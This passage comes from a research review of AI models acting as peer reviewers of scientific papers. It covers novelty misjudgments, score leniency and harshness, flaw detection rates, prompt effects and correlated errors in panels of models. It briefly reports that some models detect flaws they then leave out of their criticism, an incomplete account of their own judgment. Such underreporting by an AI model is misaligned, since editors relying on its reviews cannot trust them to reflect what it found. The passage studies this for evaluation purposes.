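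This suggests that a model's review can differ from its own judgment of the paper. A model might write in a review that a paper adds little to earlier work, but call the idea new when asked directly. Better judgment alone might not help. Across 22 models, Zyskind found that more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but also had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers. Capability had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy and 0.81 with the size of the gap, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

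The mistakes were also mostly of one kind. When the models had a paper that already answered a question, they said so plainly in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers. They seem to report earlier work readily but have trouble saying that something is new.

This may not carry over to reviews, for several reasons. The ordinary question asks for advice on a project, and a researcher may benefit from hearing about close earlier work even if the question is still open. A yes-or-no answer can't convey that nuance, so part of the gap comes from comparing a short answer with a long one. Language models also did the labelling. Finally, close earlier work did prompt much of the hedging. In another set of open questions, replacing the closest paper with a less relevant one reduced hedged answers from 61% to 33%.

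Earlier comparisons of actual reviews even found that models criticize novelty less than human referees do, although many of those models couldn't search the literature. Zyskind also had models grade the novelty of research ideas from old ICLR submissions on a five-point scale. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 60 grades to ideas that human reviewers had placed in the bottom two grades, and 48 of the 60 were in the middle of the scale. The same models that make new work sound old can therefore also grade ideas generously when reviewers consider them unoriginal.

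Models can also criticize less than their judgments support. Saunders and colleagues found that their models sometimes seemed able to detect flaws in a summary that they didn't mention in their criticism. To find out whether a model's paper reviews contain more or less criticism than its judgments support, researchers would have to ask it about each criticism separately and see how many it withdraws.

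### Repeating what the authors admit

A model can also fill the weaknesses field by repeating faults that the authors already described. Ye and colleagues collected 500 ICLR 2024 papers that explicitly discuss their limitations and compared those discussions with human and model reviews. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with these limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. Three other models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also repeated them more than human reviewers did.

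For example, a paper about training chatbots acknowledged that it relied on a single benchmark, didn't fully test larger models, mostly used fixed settings, and couldn't explain why its method worked. The model's review included all four points among the weaknesses, each with a sentence or two on why it might worry a reader. Such criticisms are accurate, but the authors already know about them.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) points out that authors sometimes admit small weaknesses while avoiding deeper ones that could get the paper rejected. A model that takes its criticisms from the limitations section would then repeat the small ones.

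Human referees may leave these points out on purpose. The NeurIPS prompt that Żurawicki and colleagues used includes a rule that authors "should be rewarded, not penalized" for being open about limitations. So the 4.5-fold difference could partly reflect a convention that human referees follow but the older models' prompts didn't mention. The comparison also measured overlap, not the number of repeated items, so it can't show how much of the surplus comes from repetition.

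Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement with newer models. The benchmark prompt that asks for "major limitations" also forbids any that the paper itself mentions, which would prevent such repetition but doesn't measure it. The closest later evidence is indirect. Scientists who commented on AI reviews of Nature-family papers rarely complained about repetition of this kind, but those reviews were limited to five items, which left less room for it.

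### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers have shown that changing the prompt can alter the length of a model's reviews and probably the number of criticisms in them. Models also list more items when researchers raise the limit on how many they can list. For training, the only clean comparison shows an effect on scores. We still lack evidence on how different training changes the number of criticisms when the model and the prompt stay the same.

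An experiment could vary all three influences independently. It would need an open model, because outsiders can't retrain GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Starting from one model that can already follow instructions, researchers would make four versions:

- one with no further training
- one trained on human reviews
- one trained on the preferences of raters who compare whole reviews quickly
- one trained on the preferences of raters who check every criticism and mark down trivial ones

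Each version would review the same papers with three prompts: a plain request for a review with no headings, a standard review form, and the same form with a note that the weaknesses field may stay empty. Half of the reviews would be limited to five items, and the rest would have no limit. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or 2,400 reviews for 100 papers. The papers should include some that specialists consider sound, because leaving the weaknesses field empty would sometimes be correct for those.

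If the request is the main cause, all four versions should list far fewer weaknesses when the prompt has no weaknesses field or lets them leave it empty. If preference training is the main cause, the version trained by quick raters should write the longest lists under every prompt, and the one trained by careful raters should not. If all four versions still write long lists when given no limit, and specialists rate the extra items as correct and important, then the models are mostly reporting real faults, and neither the prompt nor the reward explains the extra criticism.

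The limit of five would allow a further test, in which each version judges its own criticisms one by one in a fresh session, without seeing the rest of the review. If a version withdraws many items from its unlimited lists but few from its lists of five, it can identify which criticisms are worth making, and the open-ended request leads it to include the others.

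## Whether more criticism comes with lower scores

A reviewer can list many weaknesses and still give a high score. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, a model following a guideline labelled "Bad Reviewer" noted that a paper had no code, little theoretical justification and inconsistent results across tasks, then gave it a strong accept. Under the official NeurIPS guidelines, the same model marked the paper down for what was missing.

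GPT-5 shows a milder version of the same pattern. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, it raised 3.3 times as many concerns as human referees, yet the models tested rated papers systematically higher than people did. The models also praised more. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 94% of Llama's ICLR reviews, 42% of Qwen's and 32% of GPT-5's, compared with 23% of human reviews. The small difference between GPT-5 and people is weak evidence that GPT-5 praises more, since its reviews were more than seven times as long and had more room for such phrases. The evidence for Llama is stronger, because it often recommended publication although the prompt hadn't asked for a verdict.

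### Scores and weaknesses side by side

Żurawicki and colleagues recorded both scores and weaknesses, so the two can be compared for the same reviewers. The table's average scores come from their score distributions under the detailed prompt.

| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Weaknesses per strength | Average score | Scores of 7 or more, detailed prompt | Scores of 7 or more, shorter prompt |
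|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.58 | 1.76 | 5.4 | 22% | – |
| OpenReviewer | 6.25 | 1.85 | 5.5 | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 10.22 | 1.44 | 5.5 | 24% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.06 | 1.05 | 6.5 | 52% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.33 | 0.84 | 6.6 | 71% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.93 | 1.12 | 6.8 | 65% | 96% |

With the detailed prompt, three of the five models score papers more than a point higher than people do. The number of weaknesses a model lists doesn't predict whether it is one of the three. GPT-5 lists nearly twice as many as a human referee but gives almost the same average score, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 also list more than people do but score leniently.

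The ratio of weaknesses to strengths fits the scores better. The three reviewers with at least 1.4 weaknesses per strength give average scores of about 5.5, and the three with fewer than 1.2 give average scores of 6.5 or more. A model that adds praise along with its extra criticism may therefore not give lower scores. But this pattern is based on only six reviewers, and the counts cover papers from 2025, while the scores cover five years and several rating scales.

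Żurawicki and colleagues also describe the models' scores as less variable than human ones. That is true of Gemma 3, which gave 89% of papers a 6, 7 or 8. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception under the detailed prompt, because it gave 59% of papers an 8 and another 15% a 2. Those scores bore little relation to the referees' opinions. When the researchers added DeepSeek-V3 to the ICLR panels as an extra reviewer, agreement fell from 0.34 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding GPT-5 raised it slightly, to 0.36.

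GPT-5 therefore scored papers much as people do, despite its long lists of criticisms. However, many of the human reviews were public before its release, so it may have been trained on them, which would make their scores easier to match. The gain in agreement from adding GPT-5 shrank from 0.023 for ICLR 2021 to 0.004 for ICLR 2025, which is consistent with this explanation, but such small changes could also be due to chance.

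The last two columns show how much the prompt matters. With the detailed prompt, every model wrote longer reviews and gave lower scores. But that prompt also explained what each score meant at the conference in question, which could be the real cause of the lower scores. NeurIPS used a six-point scale in 2025, so a model that followed the detailed prompt couldn't give a 7 to any of that year's NeurIPS papers, which make up a tenth of the total. With the shorter prompt, the models evidently used a ten-point scale for every paper, since DeepSeek-V3 gave almost all of them at least a 7. This change of scale could account for up to ten percentage points of each difference between the columns.

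### How lenient models can be

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found the largest gap between model and human scores. It tested nine open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on papers from a collection of about 28,000. Given the full text, the models averaged between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10, which the paper describes as three to five points above human scores. The models also rated their confidence between 8 and 9 out of 10, however wrong their scores were.

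The models made their largest errors on weak papers. On average, they missed the human score by 4.5 to 6.2 points when it was 3 or lower, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 points when it was 7 or higher. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would be wrong by at least five points on the first group and at most two on the second. The small errors on highly rated papers therefore don't establish Akella and colleagues' conclusion that the models do reasonably well on them.

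In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) distinguish between models that review alone and people who use models to review. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and classed a review as LLM-aided if its vocabulary suggested that a model wrote over 15% of the text. For 10,945 ICLR papers with both LLM-aided and other reviews, the LLM-aided reviews gave higher scores, by 0.24 points for papers written by people and 0.34 for LLM-aided papers.

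The higher scores also went mostly to weak papers. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. LLM-aided reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the others when the set-aside review's score was 3 or lower, and the difference disappeared for good papers.

GPT-4o gave much higher scores when it worked alone. It gave nearly every ICLR 2025 paper a 6 or a 7, whatever the paper's quality. Its scores were 1.6 points above human ones for papers written by people and 2.2 points above for LLM-aided papers, which tend to be weaker. Among accepted papers, the gap was about 0.7 points for both groups. Sharma and colleagues suggest that referees who use a model may lower its score, ask it to be more critical, or use it only to expand on their own criticisms.

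Leniency also varies widely between models under identical instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, twelve models reviewed 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference, and gave at least an 8 to more than 90% of papers at each one. Its reviews were the shortest of the twelve models', but at an average of 194 words for strengths and weaknesses together, they were still longer than people's, which averaged 155. GPT-5.4 scored papers about half a point lower than people did at both ICLR conferences, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored them lower than people did at all three conferences.

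### Studies in which people score higher

Low scores from models are not limited to the GPT-5.4 family. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, had three older models review 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2024:

| Reviewer | Average score, ICLR | Standard deviation, ICLR | Average score, NeurIPS | Standard deviation, NeurIPS |
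|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 5.70 | 1.33 | 5.42 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.53 | 0.83 | 5.50 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 | 0.87 | 4.87 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 | 1.11 | 4.88 | 1.01 |

The two Gemini models gave clearly lower scores than people, while GPT-4o mini came close to the human average. Bonifazi and colleagues also conclude that human scores are more widely spread than the models' scores. Their data support this for ICLR, but at NeurIPS both Gemini models' scores varied slightly more than the human panels' scores. Each human score is an average over several referees, which narrows the spread, so individual referees' scores would vary more than the table suggests.

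The instructions probably explain much of the harshness. The prompt told each model to act as a rigorous reviewer for a top conference and to accept papers at about that conference's rate. ICLR accepted roughly 30% of submissions in those years, according to totals collected by Żurawicki and colleagues, but half of the papers in this sample had been accepted, so a model that followed the instruction would have had to be stricter than the referees. The human scores also date from after the authors' replies, by which time some referees may have raised their scores.

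Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared newer models with people by decision. Their 300 ICLR 2026 papers consist of 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters, and 100 accepted as talks, or "orals", which the conference reserves for a small group of its strongest papers. These are the median scores:

| Decision | Human panel | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
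| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini was lenient at every level and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers and posters about the same as the human referees did, and the small differences could be due to chance. They were stricter than the referees only on orals. None of the three models scored orals significantly higher than posters, although the referees clearly did.

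### Why the same model can look lenient or harsh

Scores that stay near the middle of the scale are too high for weak papers and too low for strong ones. The average gap between a model and people therefore depends on which papers the researchers choose. Suppose a model gives a 6 to papers that people rate 3, and a 7 to papers that people rate 8. If 70% of the papers are weak, the model looks lenient by

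0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 points

If 80% are strong, the same model looks harsh by 0.2 points.

This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 gave low scores in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. The paper's ICLR 2025 sample had equal numbers of orals, spotlights (the next-highest category), posters and rejected papers, so half the sample were orals or spotlights. A model that is stricter than human reviewers only on the best papers would give a lower average score than they do on such a sample.

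Even the strictness on orals may be partly an illusion. Papers become orals largely because their referees liked them, and some of that enthusiasm is luck. A new human panel would usually score the same papers a little lower. The variances that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS scores give a rough idea of how much. The quality that referees agree on has a variance of 1.28, and everything else adds 1.51 for a single referee. For the average of four referees, the shared part is

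1.28 / (1.28 + 1.51/4) ≈ 0.77

of the total. If one panel puts a paper two points above the conference average, another panel should put it only about 1.5 points above. That drop of half a point is as large as the gap between the human median of 6.5 and the models' 6. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting papers with a review that they then left out of the comparison. The same effect makes models look lenient on weak papers, but it is far too small to explain gaps of three to five points.

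Changing the prompt can move a model's scores by whole points. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a model gave most submissions an 8 under two ordinary prompts. When the researchers told it to be the most critical reviewer on the committee and to assume that most papers were "mediocre or flawed", it gave about 73% of submissions a 6. Teo and colleagues found that AgentReview, an earlier system, mostly gave scores between 4 and 6. They point to its instructions, which tell reviewers not to give a 7 or higher before the authors reply unless the paper is exceptional. Low scores from such a system are weak evidence of how the underlying model would score papers without those instructions.

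The role that a prompt assigns also affects how lenient a model is. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to decide, as an area chair, which to accept. It accepted only 44 (19%), although it had scored nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. The conference had accepted 107 (47%), including those 44. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o took the score labels too literally. An 8 officially means "accept", but in practice referees reserve it for very good papers.

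Differences between rating scales can also make score comparisons misleading. On accepted papers written by people, GPT-4o scored 0.71 points higher than human reviewers at ICLR and 0.76 points higher at ICML. ICLR's scale ran from 1 to 10 and ICML's from 1 to 5, so the gap covered 8% of the first scale and 19% of the second. Some scales also skip numbers. ICLR's 2023 scale had no 7, so a reviewer who thought a paper deserved one had to choose between 6 and 8. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 47% of the ICLR 2023 papers an 8 or higher, but only 0.3% of the NeurIPS 2022 papers, where 7 was available. The missing 7 could account for much of this difference, though the papers also differed.

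### What a count of weaknesses measures

The number of criticisms in a review depends on more than the paper's quality. A simple model adds up four parts:

number of criticisms = constant for the reviewer + effect of the paper's quality + effect of its other features + noise

The constant is how much a reviewer typically criticizes any paper. The other features, such as the length of the appendix, can give a reviewer more to criticize without making the paper worse. Noise is everything else, including luck in what a reviewer notices.

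In the counts from Żurawicki and colleagues, a paper's quality has little effect on how many weaknesses human reviewers list. Their reviews list an average of 5.24 weaknesses for accepted papers and 5.93 for rejected ones. This gap of 0.69 is less than a sixth of the standard deviation of human counts, which is 4.40. If counts followed a bell curve, a random review of a rejected paper would list more weaknesses than a random review of an accepted paper only 54% of the time. The real counts are skewed, so this figure is approximate, but it shows that counting weaknesses is a poor way to judge a paper even when people write the reviews.

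Phan and colleagues also found that human reviews caught a slightly larger share of the known critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points, while the five automated systems showed no significant difference. Both comparisons somewhat favour the human reviews, because the conference used those reviews to make its decisions. A referee who happens to find many faults can cause a rejection, but the models reviewed the papers after the decisions had been made.

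GPT-5 lists an average of 10.22 weaknesses, compared with 5.58 for human referees. This difference of 4.64 is almost seven times the gap between rejected and accepted papers, so differences in counts between reviewers mostly reflect who wrote the reviews. A rule that rejected every paper with eight or more listed weaknesses would reject most papers that GPT-5 reviewed but fewer than half of those that people reviewed, even if the papers were equally good.

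But if GPT-5 reviews all the papers, the constant is the same for each and doesn't change their order. GPT-5 lists about 9% more weaknesses for rejected papers than for accepted ones, or roughly 0.9 more per review. Its counts also vary less than human ones, with a standard deviation of 3.06. The same bell-curve calculation gives 58%, so GPT-5's counts separate the two groups slightly better than a single referee's do. The average of four human reviews would reach about 59% if their counts varied independently, but none of these figures is high enough to base a decision on.

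The effect of other features does more damage, because it can put papers in the wrong order even when one model reviews them all. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a reviewer adds one criticism for every ten pages of appendix:

| | Sound paper, 40-page appendix | Flawed paper, 5-page appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of quality | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of the appendix | 4 | 0.5 |
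| Total | 10 | 7.5 |

The sound paper gets more criticism because it has fuller documentation. Subtracting the constant from both totals still leaves the papers in the wrong order. A human referee who hardly looks at appendices would make this mistake less often. The size of the real effect is unknown. Ghosh and colleagues found that newer models draw much of their criticism from appendices, but they didn't measure how much each extra page adds.

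Scores follow the same kind of equation, with their own constant and their own effect of quality, so a model can list many criticisms and still score leniently. GPT-5 has a high constant for criticism and an ordinary one for scores, whereas Llama 3.3 70B writes short reviews and has a very high constant for scores. A high constant alone would not change the order of papers. But when a model's scores barely respond to quality, even a little noise can reverse the order of two papers, and a model that gives only one or two different scores leaves most papers tied.

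### An experiment with human referees

In 2026, ICML tested whether letting referees use LLMs changes their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports the experiment, which compared a conservative policy that banned LLMs with a permissive one that let referees use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text.

From 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative one. They also randomly assigned 1,920 referees who had no preference to one of the two policies, and compared the two groups' reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group.

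| | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average score, 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |

Reviews were about 7% longer for papers under the permissive policy, but scores and decisions hardly changed. In the comparison of referees, those allowed to use LLMs wrote about 5.5% more, but their scores for the same papers differed by only 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

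Reviews can thus get longer without scores changing, but this is weak evidence about reviews that a model writes by itself. Even the permissive policy prohibited referees from asking a model to find strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or judge the paper, so the criticism and the score were supposed to come from a person in both groups. The researchers also measured length rather than the number of criticisms, and some of the extra text may be smoother wording.

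Many referees ignored the rules, which makes the result harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey, 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one prohibited use. Among randomly assigned referees, a detector classed only 48.2% of reviews written under the ban as fully human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. By this measure, the ban led to only about 13 more fully human-written reviews in every 100.

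With so small a contrast, the experiment could easily miss a real effect. The leniency of 0.24 points that Sharma and colleagues found in LLM-aided ICLR reviews corresponds to about 0.14 points on ICML's shorter scale. If only 13% of the reviews changed, the average score would rise by

0.13 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 points

which is well inside the confidence interval. The survey suggests a larger contrast, with 91.5% of referees using LLMs under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the ban, but it also counts referees who only asked a model to explain a passage or correct their grammar.

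## Whether models that criticize most papers can tell sound from flawed ones

A model that recommends against most papers can still help an editor or area chair decide which papers to trust if it objects to flawed papers much more often than to sound ones.

### Four models on 200 published articles

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, on 200 articles that had already passed peer review. The articles appeared in 2026 in 20 journals covering general science, the life sciences and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Each model reviewed every article independently under a blinded protocol, for a total of 800 reviews.

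The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%). That average combines one model that did so for 17.5% of the articles with three that did so for at least 85%. One of those three did so for every article. The other two gave the remaining 370 such verdicts, and since neither reviewed more than 200 articles, each must have given at least 170.

Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each of the same manuscripts. The reviews caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws, depending on the model. Hamroun concludes that specificity and sensitivity are both low, and calls the models' output an "uneven, framing- and model-dependent signal".

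The conclusion about specificity assumes that major revision is a negative verdict and that every published article is sound. Journals routinely ask for major revisions to papers that they later publish, so this verdict often only delays publication. The models read the published versions, though, which presumably already included the changes that referees wanted. Published articles can also contain serious errors, so some of the 605 objections are probably right. But for the three harsh models to be right on the whole, most articles in these journals would need major changes.

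Some evidence suggests that such objections are mostly wrong. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models read the full text of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in almost all of them, and GPT-OSS in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. The researchers checked 30 articles and found only two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about. The share of articles with supposed errors depended much more on the model than on the journal.

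### How human referees do on similar tests

To interpret Hamroun's figures, we need to know what human referees would have done. The nearest human equivalent is the old resubmission experiment, in which journals rejected eight of the nine published articles they sent to referees a second time. Even the harshest models look ordinary by that standard, but nine papers is a very small sample.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a much larger figure for ICLR 2027, where 76.4% of the 125,031 initial human reviews gave a 1 or a 2 on a four-point scale, the two ratings on the reject side. This is very close to the models' 75.6% only by coincidence, since ICLR's reviewers read all submissions, whereas Hamroun's models read only papers that leading journals had published.

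Human referees also miss planted flaws. Dudík cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a planted flaw. *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) cites several other experiments in which flawed papers often got past referees. A model that catches 17% of planted flaws may therefore do no worse than people, although the flaws in some studies are surely harder to spot than those in others.

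The wording of the task matters too. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that Liu and Shah found models poor at spotting flaws when asked to review a whole paper but better when told to look for errors. Hamroun's models wrote full reviews, so their detection rates may understate what they could find. Prompts also affect verdicts. Guo's review prompt included a sentence saying that most submissions are not accepted and that models should neither inflate nor deflate scores. Removing it raised the share of papers that four models placed on the accept side by 8 to 21 percentage points.

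### Why an objection can carry little information

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 200 of them seriously flawed, and a model recommends against 75.6% of the sound papers and 85% of the flawed ones. The 75.6% is the average rate in Hamroun's study, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Sound papers | Flawed papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
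| Model recommends against | 605 | 170 | 775 |
| Model lets through | 195 | 30 | 225 |

Of the 775 papers that the model recommends against, 170 (22%) are flawed, compared with 20% of all submissions. Picking 775 papers at random would find almost as many flawed ones. Only 13% of the papers that the model lets through are flawed, but there are just 225 of them.

The 85% is a guess, though a reasonable one. Suppose that a model notices the flaw in 39% of flawed papers, the midpoint of Hamroun's range, and always objects when it does. If it objects to the remaining flawed papers as often as it objects to sound ones, its overall rate is

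0.39 + 0.61 × 0.756 ≈ 0.85

More than half of its correct verdicts would then have nothing to do with the actual flaw.

An objection multiplies the odds that a paper is flawed by the rate of objection to flawed papers divided by the rate for sound ones, which is 0.85 / 0.756, or about 1.12. If 20% of all papers are flawed, this ratio would have to be 2.67 for flawed papers to make up 40% of those the model objects to. To reach that ratio, a model that objects to 85% of flawed papers could object to no more than 32% of sound ones.

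Computer code allows a cleaner test, because a simulation can establish whether it works. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review correct and buggy versions of code modules for computer hardware. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but as *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) notes, they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct modules. Oversensitivity is therefore common but not inevitable, at least in short code with a written specification. Research papers are longer, and it is less clear what a correct one must contain.

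### Noticing a flaw and judging the paper

A model can find a flaw in a paper and still barely lower its score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed numbers in the text of papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. The models' reviews quoted the wrong numbers, yet a paper with five such errors lost fewer than 3.5 of the 100 possible points. When the researchers removed those numbers instead of changing them, the loss was slightly smaller, and no larger than the usual difference between two reviews of the same paper. A small penalty may be fair if the wrong numbers are slips, but a chair who read only the scores would hardly know that anything was wrong.

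Older models showed a similar gap between finding errors and judging papers. Guo reports that in Liu and Shah's experiments, GPT-4 found the inserted errors in seven of 13 short papers but chose wrongly in six of ten pairs of abstracts that clearly differed in quality. Newer models can agree on a fault and still rate the paper differently. In an example Guo describes, four models reviewed a paper that won an award at ICML 2026. All four pointed out the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but they scored the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance).

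Long lists of accurate criticisms can also make every paper look bad. Guo compared reviews by two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.6 from February 2026 and 5.5 from September. Neutral rewrites of the critiques, which kept every technical point, listed a median of 12 weaknesses per paper for the older version and 27 for the newer one. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the listed weaknesses against the text of 30 of the papers and found support for 87% of those from the older version and 83% of those from the newer one.

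Guo removed the scores from the original critiques of 79 papers and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate each paper from the critique alone. In two runs, it placed 35% and 38% of the papers on the accept side based on the older version's critiques, but only 1% based on the newer version's. Most of this difference remained when GPT-6.1 Sol rated the neutral rewrites instead, so harsh wording was not the main cause. If an editor reacts to such lists as GPT-6.1 Sol did, a thorough review will count against nearly every paper, including the sound ones.

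Some models are instead too lenient, and lenient verdicts can be as uninformative as harsh ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that multimodal models missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received.

### Ranking papers and drawing the line

A model may rank papers sensibly but set its threshold for acceptance so high or so low that nearly all of them get the same verdict.

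This happened with the two versions of Claude Opus. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Opus 4.6 placed 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 only 10%. The newer version moved 95 papers from accept to reject and none the other way. But the two versions largely agreed on which papers were better. When Guo asked both where each of 57 other papers ranked among all submissions, their answers had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

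*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) found even larger differences between models. Six AI reviewers rated the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions without writing a review first. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a specialized decision model called Jev each gave at least a weak accept to 99% of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash to 96%, Gemini 4 Argon to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 17% and Claude Haiku 5.5 to 7%. ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before. The six also ranked the papers differently, and correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

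The same model's threshold for accepting papers can depend on the setup. Gemini 4 Argon gave accept-side ratings to 80% of submissions in Leysen and colleagues' study, but to 33% of a small sample from the same conference in Guo's. The papers, prompts and rating scales differed, and Guo had the model write a full review before rating each paper.

Guo tested whether models can separate good papers from bad ones at any threshold, using papers that ICLR 2026 had already accepted or rejected. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher value than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Guo also had the models review papers that had won awards at major conferences, and excluded papers that a model recognized from both tests.

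| Model | Separates accepted from rejected, by rating | Separates accepted from rejected, by estimated rank | Award papers rated 1 or 2 | Median percentile, award papers | Median percentile, ordinary submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.49 | 0.66 | 16 of 20 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.72 | 18 of 20 | 59 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 7 of 12 | 51 | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6 of 16 | 77 | 58 |

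The two GPT models' ratings were no better than chance, because they gave nearly every paper a 2. Their estimated ranks were somewhat informative but placed award papers no higher than ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon did much better on both tests. These samples are small, with at most 40 papers that had decisions, and acceptances and awards depend on novelty and interest as well as soundness.

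Models' verdicts can also predict papers' success in other fields. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) examined GPT-4o's verdicts on finance papers from two 2024 conferences. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The model's marks for correctness and exposition accounted for the prediction, while its marks for originality and significance added nothing. This is encouraging for using models to find unsound papers, though publication is again only a rough sign of soundness.

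### Whether a panel of models does better

Conferences use several referees because one person's mistakes tend to cancel out another's. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested whether the mistakes of eight models also cancel out, using 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) lists the models' families as Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

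Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as closely as other humans did. This is not a high standard, because in Guo's data on 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, one referee's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

The panel added much less than its size suggests. The eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. To see why averaging doesn't help more, split each model's score into three parts:

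score = what the paper deserves + error that all the models share + this model's own error

Suppose a paper deserves a 4, but its confident prose leads every model to add 1.5 points. Each model also makes its own error, typically about one point in either direction. Averaging eight scores reduces the typical individual error to 1/√8, or about 0.35 points. But all eight scores include the extra 1.5 points, so their average will still be close to 5.5. Adding more models would reduce the individual errors further but leave the shared error unchanged.

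If every pair of reviewers' errors has the same correlation *r*, then *n* reviewers are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, eight models are worth 2.6 independent reviewers and a hundred are worth 3.3, which is also the limit. Human reviewers' errors are somewhat correlated too, so this is only an approximate account of Mueller's result.

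The problem also appears outside peer review. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how the meanings of two texts relate. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Together, the eight reviews in Mueller's study still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. By Fichtl and colleagues' count, one human review at ICLR covers only about 27% of the weaknesses in the others. If several referees each covered that much independently, two would miss 0.73², or 53%, three would miss 39%, and four would miss 28%. On this rough estimate, eight models cover human concerns about as well as two to four people. According to Newsroom America, the main measure of missed weaknesses also leaves out concerns that only models raised, some of which may be valid.

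Mueller's team then had models act as area chair. On 11.2% of submissions, all nine AI decision-makers disagreed with the conference's decision after reading AI reviews, compared with 5.8% after reading the original human reviews. Part of this difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on those human reviews. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their scores closer together but not closer to human scores. None of the six remedies the team tried both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

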